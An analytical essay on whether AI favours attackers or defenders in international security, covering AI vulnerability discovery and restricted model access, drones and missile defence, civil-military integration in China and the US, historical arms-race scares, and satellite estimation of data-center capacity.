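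Buchanan thought that the usual ways out of a security dilemma work badly in cybersecurity. A state can't rely only on defending its own networks, because those defenses miss some intrusions, and nothing about an intrusion shows that its purpose is defensive.

AI probably reduces the work an intrusion takes, which would let a government keep watch inside many networks at once. It should also help technicians catch intruders. But a government that goes from detecting one intrusion in ten to detecting five in ten will see five times as many, even if its rival has changed nothing.

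### When both sides search harder

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a simple model to show that easier searching for vulnerabilities can favor either attackers or system owners, depending on how much searching they do.

Let a country's software contain N flaws. An attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D, each at random. If both find the same flaw, it is useless to the attacker, because the defender repairs it. The defender misses a share (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the average number that only the attacker knows is

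A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither has more effort to spend than there are flaws to find. Here are the results for ten flaws and equal effort.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws, equal increases in effort help the attacker at first. If each finds one flaw in ten, they will rarely find the same ones, so most of the flaws the attacker finds are still unrepaired. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender, who has already repaired a growing share of what the attacker finds. If both find every flaw, the attacker has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

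They find the same pattern in a model of land war. Small armies can't guard a whole border, so an attacker can concentrate troops where the defense is thin. But if both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to guard the whole border well. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of the cost. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the extra money might have helped France more than Germany.

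The cyber model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Errors in these assumptions could favor either side. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and new code brings new flaws. The model also treats a flaw as repaired once it is found, whereas a hospital that updates its computers twice a year is exposed to flaws that the software's makers fixed months ago. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. They think it clearly favors defense only if defenders can find most of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

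Anthropic's results suggest that in early 2026 much of the world's software was still in the upper rows of the table. If one model could find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, in programs that specialists had studied for decades, defenders had not come close to finding them all.

### Defenders first

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. Fortune reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic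 said it hoped such programs would lead to a "permanent advantage for defenders".

Chinese organizations were not among the partners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) had already said that companies from China and other "adversarial nations" were using its services through foreign subsidiaries, and that governments in those countries could compel the companies to share data or help intelligence services.

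The model above shows what exclusion can do. Give two countries their own software, with ten flaws each, and let each country search both.

| | Flaws only the leader knows in the other's software | Flaws only the other knows in the leader's software |
|---|---|---|
| Both can find 2 in 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The leader can find 8, the other still 2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Both can find 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When the leader gets the new AI, it becomes safer and the other country becomes much less safe, whatever the leader wanted the AI for. The other country then has an entirely defensive reason to catch up. When it does, the leader's exposure rises from 0.4 to 1.6. This is a security dilemma, and both countries would escape it if they could find all ten.

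Chinese reactions fit this picture fairly well, though they were not uniform. An anonymous security researcher whom ChinaTalk quotes thought it made sense to let big companies check their own systems first, because the model lowered the skill that an attacker needs. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were much more worried. They argued that Glasswing members could repair their systems quickly while Chinese companies had to search on their own, which would leave Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals exposed for longer. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted a Chinese equivalent, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*

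By August, officials in Beijing also worried that the United States could use such models as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic denied them to China for normal purposes, according to NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

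At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The White House National Security Council was alarmed, according to a New York Times report summarized in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. American officials assumed that Beijing had approved the request. A government would have made the same request whether it wanted to repair its software or to attack.

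IDC's analysts probably overstated the damage in one respect. Chinese banks run a lot of the same open-source software as American ones, and when Glasswing members repair Linux, the repair is public and protects anyone who installs it. The repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it may be worse off for a while. Chinese companies are more exposed in software that only China uses, since Glasswing members have little reason to examine it.

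Anthropic's wording gave Beijing further grounds for suspicion. The Glasswing announcement said the United States and its allies must maintain a "decisive lead" in AI, and mentioned discussions with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities.

Germany, an American ally, also complained of being excluded. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, citing Politico, reports that Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, told lawmakers that European authorities had been unable to test Mythos and had to rely on countries such as Britain and the United States. France's minister for AI wanted Europe to build its own system. Since countries with little fear of an American attack also wanted their own system, China's wish for one isn't evidence of aggressive plans.

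Plattner also worried that Chinese companies might be starting to work in secret, because several had stopped updating models that they used to publish. One Chinese security firm already claims to use AI to find flaws on a scale approaching that of Mythos, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

### Drones and missile shields

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of cheap drones, some of which use AI to stay on target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. At the front, drones have mostly helped the defender. They watch the ground constantly, so troops and vehicles that gather for an assault come under fire before they can start. Russia was on the offensive for most of 2024 but took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. In terms of the land-war model, drones let thinly spread troops cover gaps that an attacker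 would once have driven through, although mines and artillery also slowed the attackers.

Away from the front, drones have helped attackers more than defenders. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 800 drones and decoys launched by Russia on one night in September 2025. Ukraine stopped most of them, but it had to protect every city and power station while Russia chose the targets. In June 2025, Ukraine struck bombers at several air bases far from the front with drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks.

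An observer can't tell much about a state's intentions from a stockpile of such drones, because the same model can stop an assault or support one. It is also unclear whether larger swarms will favor attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defenders might eventually fill the air around a target with drones, but call this far from certain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI by showing other armies what works, and that whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new systems favor attack or defense.

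Missile defense is less likely to improve as the numbers grow, because interceptors get in each other's way, which limits how many a defender can use. In the model Garfinkel and Dafoe use, an attacker fires A missiles and a defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly, each with a probability P of destroying its target. The number of missiles that get through is A × (1 − P)^(D/A). (This version leaves out missiles that miss, which the model also allows for.) If P is one half, five of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and fifty of a hundred get past a hundred. AI might raise P, for example by telling warheads from decoys. At P = 0.8, twenty of the hundred missiles would still get through, which would be a catastrophe if they were nuclear.

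The same formula shows why a poor shield can still frighten a nuclear rival. Suppose the country with a hundred interceptors strikes first and destroys ninety of its rival's hundred missiles. Ten interceptors can then target each surviving missile. Even at P = 0.5, the expected number that get through is 10 × 0.5^10, or about 0.01. Real interceptors may all fail for the same reason, which would make the true figure higher. Still, a shield that is nearly useless against a full attack can be nearly perfect against retaliation after a first strike. When the Trump administration announced its Golden Dome missile defense plan in 2025, China's Foreign Ministry objected that the plan had a strongly offensive character.

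### Finding the forces that survive

A first strike can destroy 90% of a country's missiles only if the attacker knows where they are. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines or move them on trucks. AI could help an enemy find these weapons by sorting through far more satellite images and underwater recordings than human analysts can.

If a country keeps four missile submarines at sea and its rival has a 50 percent chance of locating each one, the probability that at least one stays hidden is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 percent. If the rival's chance rises to 90 percent per submarine, that probability falls to 34 percent. With a hundred mobile launchers and a 95 percent chance of finding each, the rival would still have a more than 99 percent chance of missing at least one. A large force should therefore stay safe even against very good searching if the searcher's mistakes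 are independent, but they may not be. If all the launchers hide in the same kind of tunnel, a method that finds one may find the rest.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Others point out that an attacker must find nearly all of those forces at once, and that AI can also help the defender hide them, for instance by planning less predictable routes. In a 2018 RAND study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that the effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe AI can do as on what it can actually do. A government that believes AI has made its submarines easier to find may build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning, even if it is mistaken.

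Jervis's hypothetical peaceful power could show its good intentions by not hunting missile submarines. AI makes this harder because a navy has good defensive reasons to track submarines that threaten its ships, and the same sensors and software would also detect those that carry nuclear missiles.

### Reading conduct instead of capability

Even if an AI system looks the same whoever holds it, how a state uses it might show whether it is meant for attack or defense. Corsi and colleagues argue that whether a system serves attack or defense depends less on the technology than on who can use it, how its developer releases it and what safeguards it has. Outsiders can observe some of these factors.

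Access is the easiest factor to observe. But Corsi and colleagues ask whether a system protects society as a whole, while a state cares about its own part of that society. Access rules can also change suddenly. After the American order to Anthropic in June 2026, even friendly institutions abroad knew that the US government could cut off their access to such tools with a letter.

Observers can sometimes learn more from where a state puts its tools than from the tools themselves. A hacker in a foreign ministry's email may only be spying, but a water utility holds few secrets, so an intrusion there is more likely to be preparation for sabotage. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of American utilities and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denied involvement. Evidence of offensive preparation in cyberspace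 is rarely clearer than this, and it became available only after someone found the intruders. It still doesn't prove greed, because a state that expects an attack would also want a way to hit back.

Disclosure of flaws looks more promising. Once the maker of a program repairs a flaw, nobody can use it against anyone who installs the repair. Anthropic reported flaws to software maintainers, and for many that were not yet repaired it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the description of the flaw. When the full description comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw when it published the hash. But a hash cannot show that a company or government isn't withholding other flaws. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies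 to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which helps with repairs but could also give Chinese intelligence agencies flaws to exploit.

In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) writes that offensive realists, who like Mearsheimer expect great powers to seek dominance, think efforts to show peaceful intentions through military posture are a "doomed hope" because aggressors have good reason to hide their plans. Defender-first access strongly supports their view, because a state planning a cyberattack would also repair its own software first, to limit the damage from retaliation. In the two-country table, the leader's own exposure falls as its ability to hurt the other country grows.

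A state planning an attack would be much less willing to repair flaws in software that its target uses. Repairs to shared programs such as Linux are therefore better evidence of defensive intent than repairs to a country's own systems, so part of Project Glasswing was reassuring. But Anthropic made those repairs, and an intelligence agency in the same country could still be collecting flaws to exploit.

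### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics of offense-defense theory object that scholars have never agreed on what the balance is and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied in 1998 in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending ones, the balance is 3 to 1. They argued that analysts can estimate this ratio with the methods military planners already use to predict the outcome of campaigns.

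If the offense-defense balance were a fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending, then an attacker who could beat a $1 million defense with $3 million could beat a $2 million defense with $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this need not be true. In their example with ten flaws, an attacker who matches the defender's effort has 2.5 usable flaws on average at one level of effort and none at another. They therefore let the ratio vary with how much the defender spends. They also argue that the balance is specific to a goal, a form of conflict and a set of opponents, so there is no reason to expect a single balance for AI as a whole.

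Even the cost of an offensive cyber operation is hard to establish, and Lohn notes that estimates differ by a factor of a million. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, considered how AI might change each, and found no single answer. He doubts that one overall balance is worth looking for and prefers to ask whether AI helps attackers or defenders in each part of the conflict, which doesn't require knowing the existing balance.

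Even if the offense-defense balance could be measured, it might not be enough to predict how states will fare. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy arms and any war is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. If the same were true of AI, a gradual shift from favoring attackers to favoring defenders could leave states worse off during the transition. But the model treats states as either at peace or at war, while governments constantly hack each other without going to war.

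## Civilian AI as latent military capability

Before a government can judge whether a rival's forces are for attack or defense, it has to know that they are forces. Battleships were easy to recognize as military, but a data center may train a chatbot for a phone company one month and software that finds missile launchers in satellite images the next, on the same chips. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, argues that the civilian-or-military question therefore comes first. Asking whether a stock of chips is offensive or defensive makes little sense, but an observer can ask at every stage, from research to use, whether the work is civilian or military.

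Latent military capability is civilian capacity that a state could turn to military use within a known or feared time. It differs from dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell whether a program is civilian or military. Japan has no nuclear weapons program but could build nuclear weapons, and Hickey notes that this ability gives it leverage in security talks. Outsiders can see that Japan's nuclear program is civilian, but its neighbors still have to consider how long Japan would take to build weapons if it decided to.

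Distrust can make the distinction between civilian and military goods useless even when observers can draw it. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted goods at sea into those used only for war, those with both military and civilian uses, and those unlikely to be used in war. Kot (2025) notes in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that states abandoned these categories as soon as the world wars began, because anything that reached an enemy's civilians freed other resources for its army.

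### Enrichment plants and data centers

Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology has some military use, so they compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely and deeply a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. In Hickey's summary, states have the most trouble monitoring a technology with low distinguishability and high integration. An outsider needs a great deal of information to tell its uses apart, and gathering that information is likely to expose military weaknesses.

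Uranium enrichment is a useful comparison because centrifuges are also dual-use. Mined uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce either, so it is hard to infer a government's plans from the machines alone. The uranium is much better evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure its enrichment at the plants a country has declared, and anyone who knows the number of centrifuges can estimate how long a bomb would take.

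Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, for example, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of an old type. Each did about 0.9 units of separation work a year, which makes some 4,550 units together. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 units, or a little over 14 months of work. The small stock of enriched uranium that Iran could keep would have saved two or three months, which leaves roughly the one year that American officials claimed for the agreement. (The sum is no help with a secret plant. Iran admitted only in 2009 that it was building a second one inside a mountain near Qom.)

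Nobody can calculate how much work it would take to turn an AI model that plans deliveries for a supermarket into one that plans them for an army, because there is no agreed unit for measuring that work. Much of it may be easy, since developers can adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of specialized examples.

AI is also much more deeply integrated in the economy than uranium enrichment. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, and the rest can use nuclear electricity without doing so. Hickey cites an estimate that applications built on general-purpose models could help with around half of all the tasks in an economy. A government that limited such models for military reasons would also restrict their use in hospitals and banks. AI therefore scores badly on both dimensions, although Hickey cautions that the technology is too new for a settled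 rating.

### From data to deployment

Hickey rates distinguishability separately for each stage of a model's development.

| Stage | What an observer could examine | How easily civilian and military use can be told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| | Data | Low |
| | Compute | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | General ability, specialist knowledge | Falls as models improve |
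| Systems | Hardware | High |
| | Software, quality of available information | Medium |
| Deployment | Differences between civilian and military versions | Higher if the versions differ |
| | Civilian progress that carries over to the military | Lower if much carries over |

The inputs are the hardest to interpret but also the least threatening, since someone still has to build a model from them. Hickey rates algorithms lowest because developers guard the details and because model weights, which Hickey includes in this category, are easy to move unnoticed.

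The text used for a model's initial training reveals almost nothing about whether the model is meant for military use, because developers all use similar collections. Fine-tuning data reveals more. Satellite images and sensor readings, for example, suggest a possible military use. But fine-tuning needs so little data that a developer could do it after an inspector had left.

Hickey thinks compute is the most promising of the three. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so outsiders can trace those machines somewhat as inspectors trace uranium. A large training run also needs conspicuous amounts of power and cooling. These signs can show that somebody is training a big model, but not for whom. Chip type offers another clue, since armies often use older designs for weapons in the field, which need durable and secure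 chips more than fast ones. It doesn't help identify weapons research or intelligence analysis, which can run on ordinary chips in ordinary data centers.

Finished models are harder to classify as civilian or military the more general they are. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that handles customer complaints could summarize intercepted messages. Uncertainty about what a model can do makes classification harder still. Foreign armies can often work out a missile's range, but even a model's developers have to test it to discover its abilities, and armed forces test theirs in secret.

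Hardware gets the only high rating, and Hickey's example shows how much a technical limit can reassure a rival. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile defense system in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done badly against Russia's long-range ones, so Moscow could believe that the system was meant for Iran's missiles. A more general model that learned to predict the paths of medium-range missiles might also predict those of long-range ones, and Washington would then lose a way to show that its aims were narrow. For now, the interceptors would still limit what Aegis could do.

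At the last stage, Hickey suggests comparing how fast civilian models improve with how fast military capabilities improve as a result. If a 10 percent improvement in civilian models made the armed forces 1 percent more capable, a rival could mostly ignore new commercial products. If it made them 9 percent more capable, each product launch would matter militarily. Hickey judged in July 2024 that the ratio of military to civilian improvement was low. Nobody has a scale for measuring either rate, so the ratio helps organize the argument but can't settle it.

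All these ratings are one analyst's judgment, and one of his reassurances is out of date. He wrote that military use was somewhat limited because every company producing frontier models was American and such companies enforce rules against misuse. Chinese developers have since come close to the frontier, and several publish their models' weights, so any army can remove the safeguards.

### The company and the state behind it

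Taiwan has long led the world in making advanced chips, but this troubles Washington much less than China's progress does. The chips are alike, so the technology can't explain the difference. In an Oxford master's thesis, Kot looks for the explanation in the country that holds the technology.

Kot argues that two features of a country make it hard to tell whether its civilian technology will be put to military use. The first is the relationship between state and business. The more a private company has to serve the state's aims, the more easily officials can press it to turn over its technology for military use. The second is civil-military integration, the extent to which the civilian and defense industries share technology, staff and factories. Where they share a lot, civilian advances are likely to reach the armed forces even without official pressure.

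Both the independence of Chinese companies from the state and foreign perceptions of it have changed. Under Mao, planners ran the economy, and foreign governments saw no Chinese companies as independent. From 1978 the Communist Party made room for private business, and in 2002 it let capitalists join the party. Western observers then overestimated how far companies had separated from the state. When former president George H. W. Bush asked in 1998 how privatization was coming along, Premier Zhu Rongji explained that China was turning state assets into corporations, not privatizing them. Bush reportedly answered that "we know what's going on".

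Xi Jinping has since strengthened the Party's hold. A 2017 law obliges organizations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. In 2018 the government required all companies listed in China to set up Party cells. Government bodies have also bought "golden shares", stakes of about 1 percent that can carry a board seat. The internet regulator used one to place an official on the board of the main Chinese company of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, where he can reportedly veto content. Some scholars think the Party's influence on private companies has been more rhetorical than practical, but Kot replies that the appearance of influence is enough to make foreign governments suspicious.

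Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that most alarms Washington, aims to let the armed forces draw on the whole civilian economy, including its capital, technology and people. Mao wanted factories that could serve both military and civilian purposes, and Deng Xiaoping converted arms factories to making consumer goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2016. China's 2017 AI plan lists it among the country's core tasks.

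China has carried out the plan to different degrees in different industries. According to official Chinese sources, fewer than 3.5 percent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. The picture is different in AI. Researchers at CSET examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020 and found that private technology companies, most of them small and recently founded, made up about 61 percent of the known suppliers. An American official who assumes that a large Chinese manufacturer works for the army will usually be wrong, but the assumption is much safer for a young company that sells intelligent sensors.

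For about two decades, American policy depended on distinguishing civilian buyers in China from military ones. In 1996 the United States let civilian buyers import computers of up to 7,000 units of performance without a license, but set the limit for military buyers at 2,000. A 2007 rule reaffirmed the policy of approving exports for civilian use and refusing those that would contribute directly and significantly to Chinese military power. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology, and 97.9 percent of that went without a license.

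The Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology, also assumes that officials can identify the dangerous buyers. By April 2025 it held 1,065 Chinese names, second to Russia's 1,083. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185. Kot collected the official reasons for each listing, sorted them with a language model and checked the doubtful cases by hand.

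| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66 percent of the growth, and the notices for 175 entities mention military-civil fusion by name. Even so, officials have had trouble proving such ties. The phone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A federal judge temporarily blocked the listing in March 2021, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it two months later. The sensor maker Hesai also sued, and in October 2024 the Pentagon removed it from a similar list but immediately relisted it. Blacklisted companies can also evade a listing by reappearing under another name.

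Kot concludes that the October 2022 controls covered all of China because U.S. officials had lost faith in sorting good buyers from bad ones. The controls restricted ordinary commercial chips for any Chinese buyer, whereas earlier rules had focused on military buyers and items designed for military use. Kot quotes two export-control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who think Washington had come to see China's ability to make advanced chips as a risk, whoever used the chips.

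Kot acknowledges weaknesses in this account. It rests on one case and covers only how Americans see China. Hostility may also explain both parts of the account. During the Korean War, Washington embargoed all trade with China without trying to separate civilian from military goods, because it regarded the whole country as an enemy. A proper test would compare two periods of equal hostility in which China was easier to read in one than in the other, and Kot doubts that history provides them. Economic rivalry could matter too, since Western governments also restrict Chinese electric cars, which have hardly any military use.

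The Entity List is itself an export control, so its growth can't independently show that suspicion caused the controls. The surge after 2019 began with Huawei, which was officially listed mainly for violating sanctions on Iran. The events of 2007 also fit the theory poorly, since Hu announced military-civil fusion that autumn, a few months after Washington had made it easier for trusted Chinese companies to import controlled goods. Kot can answer that perceptions matter and Americans had not yet noticed the change. But if the controls are the main evidence of what Americans perceived, almost any history would fit the theory.

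I find the thesis most convincing on a narrower point.

 Blurred ties between companies and the state made it hard to sort Chinese buyers one by one, whatever first made Washington hostile.

### The same test in America

Kot leaves open whether Beijing finds the United States any easier to interpret. On civil-military integration it probably doesn't. The Pentagon has an office, the Defense Innovation Unit, to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. In 2025 the Pentagon also gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with ceilings of $200 million, though the amounts it pays could be much smaller (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including one each from Meta and OpenAI, as reserve officers. By Kot's criteria, which include military contracts and executives' military ties, a Chinese analyst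 would have to judge these companies hard to distinguish from the armed forces.

One specialist whom Kot cites finds that the United States has a larger and more mature security-related technology sector than China and mixes public and private institutions more deeply. Another finds that military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy that alarms Washington, was modeled in large part on the American defense industry, which Chinese planners had studied closely.

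The relationship between state and business still looks different in the United States and China, but less so than it did. American companies can sue their government and often win, and no political party has cells inside them. But in August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which is larger than any golden share. In June 2026, a government order sent in a single letter made Anthropic, a leading laboratory, withdraw its best models within days.

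In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Patell and Guest quote research which found that Chinese military writers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and treated private companies' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities". They did so even though DeepMind was a London laboratory, owned by Google's parent company, and AlphaGo only played a board game. They surely see a laboratory with a Pentagon contract the same way. The finding concerns military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and China's leaders may see things differently.

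### Commercial motives and slow conversion

Military money pays for a small part of the American AI buildout. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and other investments, while the four Pentagon awards total at most $800 million. Hickey notes that in the early days of the chip industry, Fairchild Semiconductor got up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA, so its products suited military needs from the start. Today's AI companies earn most of their money from civilian customers and design for them.

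A commercial motive is good evidence about intentions, so a Chinese analyst would be reasoning badly to infer a plan for conquest from the number of American data centers. But the motive is much weaker evidence about capability. Ford built its factories to sell cars, and during the Second World War it used its managers and methods to produce bombers. It began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

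Many military uses of AI should be slow to develop in the same way. Hickey points out that models have to be far more reliable in combat than in an office, and that armed forces must test them, connect them to existing equipment and retrain their people. A drone can't carry the chips a large model needs and can't always wait for an answer from a distant data center, so it uses different, smaller models. A rival would see trials, purchases and exercises for such uses well before it faced a finished force.

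Civilian AI can be converted to military use much faster when the military product is software. An intelligence agency that wants to search intercepted documents needs roughly the same software as a law firm. Models need little or no conversion for hacking, since attackers and defenders search for the same flaws. A rival might therefore have years of warning before the United States or China could field AI-guided drones in large numbers, but almost no warning before either used a commercial model to attack the rival's computer networks.

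## Hidden AI progress compared with countable ships and missiles

How much warning a government gets also depends on how much of its rival's work it can see. At least twice in the twentieth century, fear of a rival's ships or missiles did not match the facts, even though spies can count ships in a harbor and cameras can count missiles on a launch pad.

### Two scares over countable weapons

In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy, asked Parliament for money to build dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older battleships obsolete. The government had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts in 1911. McKenna now expected thirteen and thought four more were possible by April 1912, according to a report of his speech in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

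Anyone could count finished German ships, but guns, turrets and armor took a long time to make, and factories could make them in advance and in secret. According to The Spectator (1909), McKenna's difficulty was that Britain no longer knew how fast the Germans were building. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, shows that the Admiralty really had received intelligence that Germany was secretly ordering warships ahead of its program and collecting materials for them.

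The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, went further, calculating that Germany would have seventeen dreadnoughts to Britain's fourteen by July 1911, according to *The Country's Danger* on Papers Past. He then warned that Germany would have twenty-five by March 1912, although Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, had assured Britain that there would be only thirteen. Germany actually had nine, according to *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* on the campaign website Arming All Sides. Balfour owned shares in a company that made naval guns.

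Parliament ended the panic on July 26 by voting, 290 to 98, to pay for four dreadnoughts beyond those already planned, which would give Britain twenty in 1912 on top of its older battleships. The German assurance had not changed the outcome, as a member of Parliament complained two years later, according to Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates. The prime minister had asked for the power to build the extra four only because Germany might have seventeen, and McKenna had amended his forecast within two weeks. Britain still built all four, and the German acceleration never came.

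The second scare began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that Moscow would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959 (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). In 1961 the Soviet Union had 4, compared with 40 for the United States. Khrushchev had hoped that the United States would give up a race it thought it had lost, but it built missiles faster instead.

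Photographs ended the American belief in a "missile gap," a Soviet lead in missiles. American U-2 spy planes had covered only parts of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first Corona satellite to return film to earth photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The missile programs continued anyway, and the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

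| | Feared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 | 17 (British government), 25 (Balfour) | 9 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Hundreds by 1959 (US Air Force) | 4 in 1961 |

In both scares, officials were mainly wrong about how fast the rival was building. They estimated what its factories could produce and worried that it was producing that much. In AI, the rate of progress matters more than almost anything else, and much less of that progress produces objects that can be counted.

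### What a rival can see

Data centers are the easiest part of AI development to observe. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. They count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this gives the power the site can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

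At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each suggested a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That was unusually accurate for an intelligence estimate, since a permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

Satellite images can also be used to track AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from bare ground in October 2023. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different instants, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear in the picture. From these smears, water vapor over the cooling towers, and cars parked outside, the analysts worked out when each building started running. They estimated the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of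 power for computing. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A Chinese analyst would find it easier to do the same for American sites. American companies usually need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and local governments often post the applications online, with blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Such documents are harder to find outside the United States. Epoch's database covers mostly American sites. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 78 percent.

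Pictures can also be misread or leave out important facts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Pictures rarely show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about 50% more than Horinger, but lists the chips only as "possibly" ByteDance's.

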